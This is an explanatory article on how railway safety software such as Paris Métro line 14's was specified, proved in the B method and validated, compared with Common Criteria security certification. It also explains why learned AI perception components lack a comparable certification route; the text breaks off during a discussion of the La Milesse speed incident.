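# Certifying Paris Métro software and Common Criteria products, and whether AI components can be certified the same way

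## What certification is, and the two cases examined

Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the developer that a product meets stated requirements, based on evidence the body has examined. Aircraft, lifts and payment cards all go through some form of it before use. Software is hard to certify because a program can contain an error that years of testing never trigger. In the 1990s, engineers and governments developed demanding procedures for certifying it. Two of these are the procedure used for the safety software of Paris Métro line 14, which opened in October 1998, and the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products such as smart cards and firewalls.

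Components that learn their behaviour from data have no comparable route to certification, at least on the railways. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that there is no standardised way to certify a deep-learning model there. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, most of them engineers at the train maker Alstom, write that the industry keeps AI out of its safety-critical functions. The survey gives non-deterministic behaviour and limited interpretability as the reasons. Non-determinism is the weaker explanation, because a network that engineers have frozen after training normally gives the same answer for the same image. A more basic obstacle lies in the requirements, for reasons that depend on what a certifier does.

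### Claim, evidence, examination, decision

Certification starts with a claim about what a product must do or must never do. Someone collects evidence for the claim, a person who did not build the product examines it, and someone with the authority to refuse certification decides whether to grant it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes much the same order. It starts with requirements, followed by testing, inspection or audit to produce evidence, and then a decision on whether the evidence is sufficient, which is announced in an "attestation". Surveillance can later check that the attestation still holds. A test report alone is therefore not a certificate, because it records what happened in a test but not whether that was enough.

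A certificate is worth no more than the requirement behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which a standard for the cord alone can't show to be electrically safe, however carefully a laboratory tests the cord, because the standard leaves out the heating element. They also distinguish a performance standard, which specifies how much pressure a water pipe must withstand and how to test it, from a design standard, which specifies the metal and the diameter. They prefer performance standards where possible. That preference seems convenient for AI, because one can measure what a trained network does without being able to explain how it does it. But the pipe example depends on anybody being able to see whether a pipe has burst at the specified pressure.

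ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for certification vocabulary, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which may be detailed or general. A requirement therefore doesn't have to be a specification in the strict sense, meaning a statement precise enough to decide whether any given behaviour is correct. The standard's entry on attestation, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces for a European data-infrastructure project, notes that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

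### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product, typically the customer, examines it. In a third-party check, the product is examined by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant from another firm who acts for the supplier and under its control still performs a first-party check.

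Line 14 went through more than one kind of check. Matra Transport International, which developed the train control software, checked its own work. RATP, the Paris public transport operator that ordered the line, ran its own validation of the software, and public authorities still had to approve the line before it could carry passengers. A newspaper could call the software "independently certified" based on any of these checks, even one by a separate team inside Matra.

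Professionals use the word "independent" just as loosely. RATP (2019), in a tutorial on its methods, described its assessment of safety-critical systems as "internal and independent", meaning internal to the operator and independent of the supplier. The operator has good reason to check carefully, since it will run the trains and answer for an accident, but it also wants its line to open. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence (freedom from someone else's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), and a customer can be wholly independent of its supplier without being impartial.

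In the strict vocabulary, only a third party can certify, and a customer's attestation has no name of its own. ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect the public among the bodies with a user's interest, so a transport authority that approves a metro would count as a second party, and its approval would not be a certification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a mostly French group from the aerospace, car and rail industries, uses "certification" much more loosely, without necessarily implying an external authority. The definition at the head of this section is between the two. It requires a body other than the developer but does not specify which, so the body has to be identified in each case.

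### Accidents and attackers

Line 14's certification concerns safety, which is protection against harm from accidents and faults such as a failed circuit, a programming error or fog, while the Common Criteria concern security, which is protection against harm that somebody is trying to cause. Engineers can estimate how often faults will occur and set a limit, because faults are not aimed at the weakest point in a design. An attacker looks for that point and can repeatedly use any input found to defeat the system, so a low failure rate in ordinary service is weak evidence of security.

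Trained networks make the distinction somewhat less clear. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong, and illustrate them with a classifier of railway signals. Dirt on a lens is unlikely to produce such a pattern.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) distinguishes two parts of safety. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions. A newer car standard covers systems that work exactly as built but still cause harm because their sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera with flawless electronics and code can still miss a person at dusk.

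Railway engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each level sets a range for the tolerable rate of dangerous failures. The rates below are from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, for one function | Average time between failures |
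|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues translate SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which fits only the strict end of the SIL 4 range. In their examples from the Copenhagen metro, control of the speed profile is a SIL 4 function and door management is SIL 3. A fleet accumulates operating hours faster than a single train. Fifty trains that each run their own copy of a function for twenty hours a day log 365,000 hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the fleet would average one about every 270 years.

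Nobody can confirm such a figure by watching trains run. For software, the level works indirectly by setting how rigorous the development has to be. Salay and Czarnecki say that for cars, enough rigour in development makes the remaining risk from software failure acceptable, and they describe the railway approach as similar. This principle does not depend on measuring the program's error rate. A trained network's error rate is easy to measure on a set of images, but the usual kinds of rigour are hard to apply to it.

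Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the SIL rates and find it far too low. They are surely right about the gap, but the two measures do not convert directly, because accuracy is a share of inputs and a hazard rate counts failures per hour. Converting between them depends on how many images the system processes per hour and whether its mistakes cluster on successive images.

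### Line 14 and the Common Criteria

*A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi et al., 2026) describes line 14 (project name Météor) as the first fully automated line in the RATP network. On a driverless train, train operation (ATO) controls acceleration and braking, while train protection (ATP), on which safety depends, stops the train before it exceeds its speed or distance limit. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that experts who tried mathematical proof on an earlier system, SACEM, were able to fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had not revealed. RATP learned from this that tests could miss errors in train protection, so it paid for an industrial toolkit for the B method, in which developers prove that a program satisfies its specification. In 1995 it required Matra to use the method for line 14's train protection. The line opened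 three years before the first edition of EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, came into force.

The Common Criteria apply to many kinds of IT products. A developer writes a Security Target, which states the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security claims. A licensed laboratory evaluates one exact version and configuration of the product, called the Target of Evaluation, against that document, and a national body certifies the result. For common types of product, a Protection Profile provides a reusable set of requirements. An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, sets the depth of the evaluation. An EAL does not specify a failure rate, as a SIL does, so EAL 4 is not equivalent to SIL 4.

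### A person on the track

An AI component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. One example is a camera system at the front of a train that must detect a person on the track. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) explains that a closed metro can do without such a system because restricted access and platform doors let it safely assume that the track is clear. Railways with level crossings or open platforms can't make that assumption, so they usually use a camera with a learned model instead.

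*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) studies driverless freight trains and defines the dangerous failure as the detector signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The paper also distinguishes the train's reaction to an alarm from the detector itself. Engineers can specify and certify the reaction by conventional methods. The learned detector falls outside the existing railway standards because its safety depends on the choice of training data as well as on the code.

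A rule for the reaction might be "if the detector reports a person within stopping distance, apply the brakes". Distance and speed are numbers, and the rule settles every case. A rule for the detector would have to start from the image it receives. A two-megapixel colour image consists of about six million numbers, each from 0 to 255, and a complete rule would assign every possible arrangement of them to "person" or "no person". Such a rule is hard to write because nobody knows how to describe, in terms of those numbers, what all images of persons have in common. The number of cases is not the obstacle, since the braking rule also covers an enormous number in one line. The same person produces quite different pixels when standing, lying down, in snow or half hidden by a signal post. A life-size poster can also produce nearly the same pixels as a person, so the image does not always determine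 the right answer.

Defining a concept in words does not help much. Delseny and colleagues try "pedestrian", which a dictionary defines as a person going on foot, but this leaves out people in wheelchairs. If "person" is used instead, the dictionary leads on to "human", and the substitutions never end. They grant that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It causes more trouble in the tasks people give to machine learning, where the concept is furthest from the data. Train drivers never needed a definition of a person. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls the difference between what people intend and the requirements they can write down the "semantic gap", and traces it to the transfer of perception and decisions from an accountable human to a machine.

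In practice, engineers point to examples. The benchmark of Bätz and colleagues has 2,500 images for detecting objects and rails. The images contain 8,785 labelled persons, and annotators drew the boxes that label them. Annotators may draw one box around a distant crowd, or mark an object "ignore" when they are unsure what it is. The examples therefore give the least guidance in doubtful cases, where a rule would be most useful.

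Salay and Czarnecki think a training set cannot stand in for a specification, because it is always incomplete and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. Delseny and colleagues answer that the dataset must count as part of the specification, and is sometimes the only way to state the function. They expect it to be as complete and correct as written requirements, but they concede that representativeness may be impossible to achieve for images from an open environment, which brings their position closer to Salay and Czarnecki's.

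Partial requirements are still possible. For a cancer-screening system, *AMLAS* suggests setting required rates of true and false positives, and a railway could do the same for its camera. A laboratory could check those rates using labelled images, but could not determine from them which people the detector may miss.

To measure the loss for cars, Salay and Czarnecki weighted each software method in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable without a specification, even when people can read the implementation. Their count covers one industry's list of methods and leaves out the assessor and the final decision. Finding which parts of the line 14 and Common Criteria procedures depend on a complete specification requires going through both step by step.

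## Specifying and proving the software of line 14

Safety bugs in SACEM led RATP to require proof for line 14. SACEM protected trains on line A of the RER, the suburban express network that runs through Paris, and was the first train protection system on RATP's network to depend on software. The software had about 60,000 lines, according to *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019). Bonvoisin recounts that unsafe behaviour appeared during tests on the line, after the engineers had finished validating the software.

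SACEM already ran on a "coded processor", which attaches an arithmetic code to each value so that an error in calculation or memory shows up as a mismatch. In *Le CBTC*, Dolle (2007), an engineer at Matra Transport International's successor, Siemens, points out that this technique only ensures that the computer follows the source code, so it gives no protection if the programmers have written the wrong instructions.

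A group of experts including Jean-Raymond Abrial and Stéphane Natkin therefore set out to prove the finished program correct. They annotated the code with preconditions and postconditions, which state what must be true before a routine runs and what will be true afterwards. They checked the code against these annotations partly by machine. They also rewrote the specification in mathematical language and checked by hand whether the annotated code conformed to it. Dolle credits the exercise with finding about twenty design errors. Blanc and Ordioni count more than ten unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989. Both counts can be right, since not every design error endangers a train.

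The exercise was also very expensive for RATP, because it started from a program that wasn't written with proof in mind. Guy Laffitte, an engineer at the French statistics institute who took one of Abrial's courses in 1985, describes the alternative in the BCS-FACS newsletter *FACS FACTS* (2026), in an issue with tributes to Abrial, who died in 2025. One starts with a specification that one can prove and then considers only programs that implement it, instead of trying in vain to prove things about arbitrary programs. Abrial built the B method on this idea.

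A second bad experience contributed to RATP's choice of the B method. *The Big Picture* (Lecomte, 2021), a set of slides from the company that now develops the B tools, traces the industrial use of B to the automation of metro line D in Lyon, which had budget and schedule problems. RATP shared the cost of the industrial toolkit, Atelier B, with the French national railways and the transport research institute INRETS. Turning a prototype into the finished tool took them five years and €3 million.

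### The abstract model

A B project starts from requirements in ordinary prose, which *On B* (Abrial, 2025) advises rewriting as a list of properties. Some properties concern the data at every moment ("no two trains occupy the same section"), and others concern how the data may change. The client has to agree to the rewritten text because it becomes the contractual basis of the project. Dolle describes the equivalent document at Siemens as a mixture of French, equations, state diagrams and B notation, with the author free to use whichever makes a point clearest.

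Engineers then translate this document into an abstract model, written in set theory and logic. The model has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a property that must hold in every state the program can reach. Abrial warns against transcribing all the requirements at once. The modeller starts with the few properties that express the essence of the system and adds the rest gradually, so that each addition is small enough to prove.

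Set theory suits railways quite well. A train can be described as a set of positions on the track, a forbidden zone as another, and a danger is often an overlap between the two. At this stage nobody needs to decide how a computer will store the sets or in what order it will examine them.

### A worked example

Take a program that keeps two whole numbers. The first, *front*, is the position of the front of a train in metres along the track, and the second, *limit*, is the farthest point the train may reach. The invariant is:

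*front* ≤ *limit*

The program has one operation, which moves the train forward. It receives a number *d*, the distance the train would cover in the next cycle if nothing held it back. In the abstract model, the operation may set *front* to any value from the present *front* up to *limit*. A program would have to determine where the train ends up, but this specification only forbids reversing and passing the limit, and leaves everything else open. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, describe the specifications of real train protection software as non-deterministic in the same way. They want the specification to differ enough from the algorithm that the proof doesn't just compare a text with its own copy.

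Atelier B uses the model to generate proof obligations, which are logical statements that must be proved for the model to be correct. Two obligations concern the invariant. The starting values must satisfy it, and every operation that begins in a state satisfying it must end in another such state. Here the second obligation is to prove that if *front* ≤ *limit*, and the new position lies between *front* and *limit*, then the new position is at most *limit*, which is true by definition. By induction, proving both obligations guarantees that the invariant holds after any number of moves.

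The next step is refinement, in which a more concrete description replaces the abstract one. An engineer writes an operation that a computer can carry out:

*front* := min(*front* + *d*, *limit*)

The symbol := means that *front* takes the value on the right, which is the smaller of *front* + *d* and *limit*. A refinement must add no new behaviour, so the new value has to be one that the abstract operation allowed. The obligation is:

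if *front* ≤ *limit* and *d* ≥ 0, then *front* ≤ min(*front* + *d*, *limit*) ≤ *limit*

The right-hand inequality holds because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. The left-hand one holds because *front* is at most *front* + *d*, as *d* is not negative, and at most *limit*, by the invariant, so it is at most the smaller of the two.

Let *front* = 90, *limit* = 100 and *d* = 20. The abstract operation allows any position from 90 to 100. The refinement compares 110 with 100 and sets *front* to 100, which is within that range. Suppose a programmer had forgotten the limit and written *front* := *front* + *d*. The train would be at 110, ten metres past its limit. The obligation for this version would require *front* + *d* ≤ *limit* in every case, which nobody can prove because these values are a counterexample. A test with *d* = 5 would have put the train at 95 and passed.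 Testers would have caught the error only if they had tried a train close enough to its limit, whereas a proof has to cover all the values.

The proof depends on the condition *d* ≥ 0. If *d* were −5, the refined operation would move the train back to 85, which the specification forbids. In B the engineer states *d* ≥ 0 as a precondition of the operation, and each call to the operation from elsewhere in the program creates an obligation to prove that the number passed is not negative. Someone also has to prove that *front* + *d* does not exceed the largest whole number the computer can store.

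An operation that left *front* unchanged, so that the train never moved, would also pass all of these proofs, because the specification did not require the train to move.

Dolle gives a slightly larger example, which contains a mistake that proof exposes. The requirement is that a train in a forbidden zone must trigger its emergency brake. In the abstract model, the train and the zone are sets of positions, and the program must brake exactly when the two sets overlap. The refinement represents each set by its two end points and replaces the overlap with a chain of comparisons, which gives eight obligations. In one of the eight cases, the program does not brake if the front of the train is at or before the start of the zone. Dolle leaves the proof of this case as an exercise, but the case can't be proved. A train that covers positions 80 to 100 and a zone that covers 100 to 120 share position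 100, so the specification requires braking, but the program doesn't brake. Changing "at or before" to "before" makes the obligation provable. Dolle may have planted the error, but it's an ordinary one that a reviewer could easily miss.

### From sets to Ada

Real refinements also change how the program stores its data. Atelier B's slides *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) give an example from the software for the driverless shuttle at Roissy (Charles de Gaulle) airport. The software's abstract model has a variable for the set of occupied blocks (sections of track). The concrete model has a table with a TRUE or FALSE entry for each block. A linking statement specifies that the set consists of exactly those blocks whose entry is TRUE. When an abstract operation adds a block to the set, the concrete operation changes an entry in the table, and an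 obligation requires the link to hold afterwards.

Engineers refine the model until all of it is in B0, which ter Beek and colleagues describe as the part of the B language that contains only deterministic constructs, which a tool can translate directly into a programming language. B0 has no choices from sets, only ordinary assignments, conditions and loops. For line 14, the engineers refined the model by hand, and a tool then translated the B0 into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. The translation is not proved, and Siemens guards against mistakes in it by using two independently built translators.

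### Proving 27,800 obligations

A real project generates far more proof obligations than anyone wants to prove by hand. When the developers of Atelier B began work, no existing prover could handle these obligations. They mix set theory with arithmetic, and according to Lecomte's article in BCS-FACS, a single obligation may come with tens of thousands of hypotheses. The developers also had to keep the average proof time below ten seconds per obligation. At that rate, line 14's 27,800 obligations would have taken about 77 hours.

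The automatic prover derives new hypotheses from those it has, and it simplifies the goal or splits it into smaller goals. It stops when the goal is reduced to "true" or when no rule applies. If the proof fails, the model may contain an error, as with *front* + *d*, or the obligation may be true but beyond the prover. An engineer has to find out which and, if the obligation is true, guides the prover through the argument interactively. A B project counts as valid only when every obligation has a proof.

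*Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project* (Behm, Benoît and colleagues, 1999) reports the results for line 14. The models came to 115,000 lines of B, from which the tools produced 86,000 lines of Ada. The prover handled 81% of the 27,800 proof obligations without help, and 92% after the engineers customised it for the project. The engineers proved the remaining 2,254 interactively. Without the customisation, they would have had about 5,300 left to prove.

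Users can customise a prover by adding mathematical rules. A false rule could let the prover "prove" a false obligation, so the rules need proofs of their own. Lecomte and colleagues mention 3,000 added rules for a typical train protection project. The tools proved 85% of them, and people proved the rest by hand.

Matra also used the share of proof obligations proved automatically as a quality gate, with thresholds of 90% and 80%. Every obligation must eventually be proved, but a model on which the prover often fails is probably wrong somewhere or more complicated than it needs to be. In either case, rewriting the model makes more sense than spending months on interactive proofs.

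All these figures come from the developer, Matra, which employed Behm and colleagues and had an interest in presenting the project as a success. But a tool counts the obligations and proofs, which leaves less room for flattering judgement than a claim about quality would. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), a page by CLEARSY, the company behind Atelier B, quotes praise from the customer, RATP. Its Claude Hennebert called the software "almost perfect the first time" in April 1998, six months before the line opened. RATP's own validation team nevertheless recorded anomalies in the software.

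Published figures for the size of the software differ. Some accounts give 150,000 lines of Ada for line 14 instead of 86,000, because they include data. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* explains that the running software combines the Ada program with data. Tools generate the program from the B model, while a separate process produces the data from a description of the line and the characteristics of the trains. If both counts are right, the data account for about 64,000 lines. Counts of the B models vary even more. Lecomte and colleagues write of "over 110,000" lines, close to Matra's figure, but Blanc and Ordioni give 500,000 in a chart and don't explain how they counted. The 115,000 lines of B and 86,000 of Ada are the best figures to use, because they come from the people who wrote the software and belong to the same count as the proofs.

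### The Roissy shuttle

For the Roissy shuttle, which opened in April 2007, Siemens used the process it had inherited from line 14, with more automation. The table compares the two projects. The Roissy figures are for the safety software of the trackside control unit.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 184,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,600 |
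| Proved automatically | 92%, after customising | 97% |
| Proved interactively | 2,254 | 1,400 |

Both projects produced about one obligation for every four lines of B. The Roissy model was 60% larger than line 14's, but engineers had fewer obligations to prove interactively. The prover's 97% share includes 2,000 obligations proved using 61 "generic demonstrations", proof recipes that engineers wrote once and the tool applied wherever they fitted. Without those obligations, its share is 92%. The engineers also validated 290 proof rules, 243 with a second prover, 27 semi-automatically and 20 by hand.

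The greater change was in refinement, where tools wrote 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B (64%) by applying standard rules, such as the one that turns a set into a table. The generated code was about 10% less efficient, but the project accepted this because development became much cheaper. Automatic refinement doesn't weaken the proof, since the proof obligations are the same whether a person or a tool writes the refinement. If the tool makes a mistake, some obligation becomes unprovable.

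According to the Atelier B slides, the abstract model took 55% of the labour and the concrete model 24%, with the rest going on start-up, management and finishing. A third of the work on the abstract model went into questions, answers and the study of documents. Across both models, proof took about 27% of the total effort. Clarifying the specification took about 18%, even though it ran to 230 pages and already set out in detail what the software should do.

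Line counts are no more reliable here than for line 14. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives 256,653 lines of B, including comments, for the shuttle's section controllers. It also gives 62,056 proofs, while the slides give 43,600. Comments don't affect the number of proofs, so CLEARSY may have counted a later version of the software.

### Preparation and cost

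Matra spent four years preparing the method and the tools, but its engineers needed only two weeks of training before they could work on the project. This doesn't mean that anyone can learn B in two weeks and work alone. Lecomte and colleagues describe the usual team as software engineers who are comfortable with abstraction, plus a "local guru", usually with a doctorate, who acts as technical referee. They recommend close support in the first months as well as introductory courses. Siemens eventually wrote down what it had learned in a 200-page guide to B development. Bonvoisin adds that people with the right skills were rather hard to find until the mid-2000s.

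B's supporters maintain that once a company has made that investment, using B costs no more than ordinary development. The clearest such claim concerns a later project, the Canarsie line of the New York subway, for which Siemens produced nearly 270,000 lines of B. ter Beek and colleagues report that the Siemens team at first saw B as an extra burden but concluded that the total cost, from specification to certification, was lower than with conventional methods. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, finds more cautiously that costs "turned out to be lower than might have been feared", because the finished product arrives sooner.

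The explanation is plausible, because engineers who use B do more work early on, when mistakes are cheap to correct, and less during testing. But Siemens built the Canarsie software only once, so it was comparing a real project with its own estimate of what a conventional one would have cost. By then Siemens also had more than a decade of experience, a stock of proved models from earlier lines, and a toolkit that French public bodies had helped to pay for. Line 14 had few of these advantages, and a company using B for a single product would have even fewer.

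### The tests that proof replaced

Part of the saving comes from not needing unit tests. In conventional development, engineers write a detailed design, then the code, and then unit tests, which check each small piece of code against its part of the design. With B, the refinement proofs do this checking for every permitted input, whereas unit tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. According to ter Beek and colleagues, neither line 14 nor the Roissy shuttle had any unit testing of its safety-critical components.

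Proof also replaced some integration tests, which check that the pieces work together. When one B operation calls another, it must satisfy the other's precondition, such as *d* ≥ 0 in the worked example. A proof obligation covers each such call, so testing it as well would add little. The obligations do not cover the parts of the system that engineers write without B, such as those that read sensors or load the description of the track, so integration tests of their connections to the B software remained.

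Functional testing, which checks whether the complete software does what the specification requires, was not reduced. Dolle insists that testers at Siemens always derive these tests from the prose specification, never from the B model. If the modeller misread a requirement, a test based on the model would repeat the error, and the software would pass.

Reviewers also compare the model with the prose. They need to read only the abstract model, because the proofs show that the more detailed levels below it conform to it. On the Canarsie line, the safety team therefore had to analyse less than half of the B. At Roissy, the abstract model was 39,000 lines, about a fifth of the total.

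## Checking what the proofs leave out

A complete B proof shows that a program conforms to its abstract model. It doesn't show that the model describes a safe railway, or that the computer on the train runs the program as the engineers proved it. Yang and Jacquot point out in *Prouvé ?* that the word "correct" makes this difference easy to miss. Specialists in formal methods call software correct if it is logically consistent, while a certifier wants to know whether it suits the needs and constraints of its intended use.

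On line 14, five things could still have been wrong after the engineers had proved all 27,800 obligations.

| What could still be wrong | Check used for line 14 |
|---|---|
| The specification or the abstract model | Reviewers compared the model with the written requirements |
| A proof rule that engineers had added to the prover | Engineers proved each added rule, by machine or by hand |
| The translation from B0 to Ada | Two independently written translators |
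| The compiler or the hardware | A coded processor, which checks the calculations while the trains run |
| The data describing the track and trains | RATP reversed the process that generated the data and checked safety properties |

### The model, the rules and the translators

People have to compare the model with the requirements by reading them, and the errors they find hardest to spot are omissions. The *front* and *limit* example, for instance, has no requirement that the train should move.

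Dolle notes that the B language has no direct way to express a real-time constraint. Engineers therefore assume that the program runs at constant intervals and count cycles instead of seconds. The hardware has to guarantee the interval. If a cycle took twice as long as assumed, every proof would still hold, but the train would travel twice as far between position checks.

A false proof rule can be hard to recognise. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "if *a* × *c* ≤ *b* × *c*, then *a* ≤ *b*", which looks like ordinary algebra but fails when *c* is negative. With *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *c* = −1, the first inequality is true (−5 ≤ −3) but the second is false. Behm and colleagues report that Matra tried to prove every added rule automatically, turned to manual proof when that failed, and found several errors in the rules this way.

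The two translators protect against an error that is in only one of them. They would not help if both teams had misread the definition of B0 in the same way, but B0 is so simple that there isn't much to misread.

### The Vital Coded Processor

The coded processor built for SACEM, also known as the Vital Coded Processor, protects against faults in the compiler and the hardware. It stores each variable as two numbers, the ordinary value and a control number. In Dolle's formula, with the names simplified:

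*control* = −(2ᵏ × *value* mod *A*) + *B* + *D*

Here 2ᵏ and *A* are large fixed numbers, *B* is the variable's signature, and *D* is a number that changes in every cycle. "Mod *A*" means the remainder after division by *A*, so under the formula, 2ᵏ × *value* + *control* always has the same remainder as *B* + *D*.

For example, suppose 2ᵏ = 16, *A* = 97 and, for now, *D* = 0. The variable *front* has the value 90 and the signature 20. Dividing 16 × 90 = 1,440 by 97 leaves a remainder of 82, so the control number of *front* is −82 + 20 = −62. The variable *d* has the value 5 and the signature 31. Since 16 × 5 = 80 is less than 97, the remainder is 80 and the control number is −80 + 31 = −49.

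To calculate *front* + *d*, the processor adds the values to get 95 and separately adds the control numbers to get −111. The check is then 16 × 95 − 111 = 1,409, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 97. This remainder is the sum of the two signatures, 20 + 31. A tool could predict 51 from the source code alone, without knowing where the train was, because the signature depends on which variables the program uses and what it does with them, not on their values.

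Various faults would change the remainder:

- If a memory fault turns 95 into 94, the remainder is 35.
- If the compiler has produced a subtraction instead of an addition, the value is 85, the control number is −13 and the remainder is 86.
- If the program adds *limit* (value 100, signature 44) instead of *d*, the remainder is 64.

An ordinary checksum would catch the memory fault but miss the other two, because the value and the control number are still consistent in those cases. The signatures catch both. The formula includes *D* to catch values left over from the previous cycle, which have the right signature but contain the old *D*.

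Some errors go undetected. If a fault turned 95 into 192, the remainder would still be 51, because the two values differ by 97. The check would miss about one random error in 97. In Siemens's systems *A* is on the order of 10¹⁴, so the chance of missing an error is about 10⁻¹⁴. Dolle puts the resulting rate of dangerous failures for the whole train control system of New York's Canarsie line below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

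At the end of each cycle, a separate piece of fail-safe hardware compares the signatures with the predicted ones. If they differ, it switches all outputs to their restrictive state. Unreliable hardware would therefore cause delays, with only that tiny probability of an accident. The method also lets Siemens use an ordinary, uncertified commercial compiler. However, it assumes that the compiler and the tool that predicts the signatures don't have the same defect, and Siemens relies on their separate origins for this. The French research institute INRETS and the German inspection company TÜV InterTraffic later certified an industrial version of the processor under the name Digisafe.

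### No bugs, or 110 anomalies

Matra and RATP published different accounts of what testing found. Behm and colleagues, who worked for Matra, report that nobody found a bug in the B software during functional validation, integration, tests on the line or early service. Boulanger and Gallardo, writing for RATP in 2000, report 110 anomalies in the safety software and 400 safety-related criticisms of its specifications.

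RATP deliberately used different methods from Matra's, though it later also began to prove properties of suppliers' code. For each safety function, its team studied the specification and listed the properties the function should have. Some described correct behaviour. For example, Boulanger's later slides include the rule that a train may receive a target (a point it must not pass) only if its position is known and it is running automatically. Other properties described situations that must never arise, such as a target beyond another train.

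The team then built a simulation model of the function and used it to choose tests. It ran the tests on the real equipment, connected to a simulator of the rest of the line, and checked each result against the model. In all, it produced 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests.

Timing may explain part of the difference. RATP's team worked in parallel with Matra and counted anomalies over three versions of the software, while Matra's engineers may have had only the finished version in mind. But this holds only if the earlier versions reached RATP before Matra had finished proving them, or if the anomalies were ones that proof can't detect. Neither account gives the state of the proofs for the versions RATP tested.

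The two teams may also have counted different software. Behm and colleagues described the programs written in B. Boulanger and Gallardo refer to the safety-critical software "as a whole", which could include the parts written without B. They add that the anomalies came from "3 different applications". These are probably line 14's three types of controller, which are on the trains, in each section of the line and at the level of the whole line. However, Boulanger's slides list three applications on every computer, for safety, other functions and data transmission. If RATP meant those, some of the anomalies were outside the B code.

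The meaning of "bug" probably matters most. If a requirement is wrong and the program implements it faithfully, the developer can truthfully report no bugs, but a validator checking safety properties will still record an anomaly. Boulanger and Gallardo also say that all "safety-critical anomalies" had been dealt with before the latest version was released, which suggests that some of the 110 were less serious.

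The published sources don't settle the question, because neither account lists the anomalies or sorts them by cause. Like Matra, RATP's laboratory had something to gain, since it obtained official accreditation for its validation process in 1999 and had reason to show that its tests found anomalies. The two sides agree about the trains' record in service. Boulanger's slides describe line 14 as running without problems since 1998, and Dolle wrote in 2007 that no anomaly had appeared in software developed this way since the line opened.

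The 110 anomalies are also fairly few for a program of this size. They come to a little over one per thousand lines of Ada, spread over three versions, which is compatible with Hennebert's phrase "almost perfect". The 400 criticisms are harder to reconcile with the idea that proof made the other checks a formality, because they concerned the specifications, which were the starting point for the proofs.

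### The track data

Matra kept the program separate from the data so that the same program could run on every section of the line. The proofs therefore rely on assumptions about the data. Matra wrote these assumptions into the B model and also used them as the specification for the tool that generated each computer's data. If the data break an assumption, the proofs no longer guarantee anything about the running system.

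RATP checked the data with a tool that reconstructed the original description of the track and trains from the finished data for each computer, then compared the result with the original. Another tool checked safety properties case by case, for example that the track circuits (the sensors that detect trains) form an unbroken chain along the line and that each route agrees with the position of its switches. Boulanger and Gallardo write that the reconstruction alone revealed "a great many errors", but they don't give a number. The checks also found acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

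Reversal can't find a mistake in the original description. If someone entered the wrong speed limit there, the tool reconstructs the same wrong limit and reports a match.

### La Milesse

On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes changed tracks near La Milesse, outside Le Mans, at 165 km/h, over switches designed for 100 km/h. *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), by the French land transport accident investigators (BEA-TT), traces the incident to one wrong number. The cab display showed a limit of 170 km/h, and the driver kept to it. The jolt threw a barman off balance, but nobody was hurt and the train was undamaged.

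The incident doesn't count against the B method, since the supplier, now called Hitachi Rail STS, had not used formal methods for this equipment. The error was in the data for this line, not in the general software of the trackside computer that sends trains their speed limits. The usual limit for changing tracks on a French high-speed line is 170 km/h, but three of this line's crossovers (pairs of switches that connect parallel tracks) had lower limits. Two were limited to 100 km/h because the designers had planned for freight trains there. The third, at the western end, was limited to 80 km/h and eased traffic between Rennes and the two lines towards Paris. One employee spent a month typing in the data for the whole line from paper plans and entered 170 for all three.

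Five sets of checks could have caught the mistake at La Milesse:

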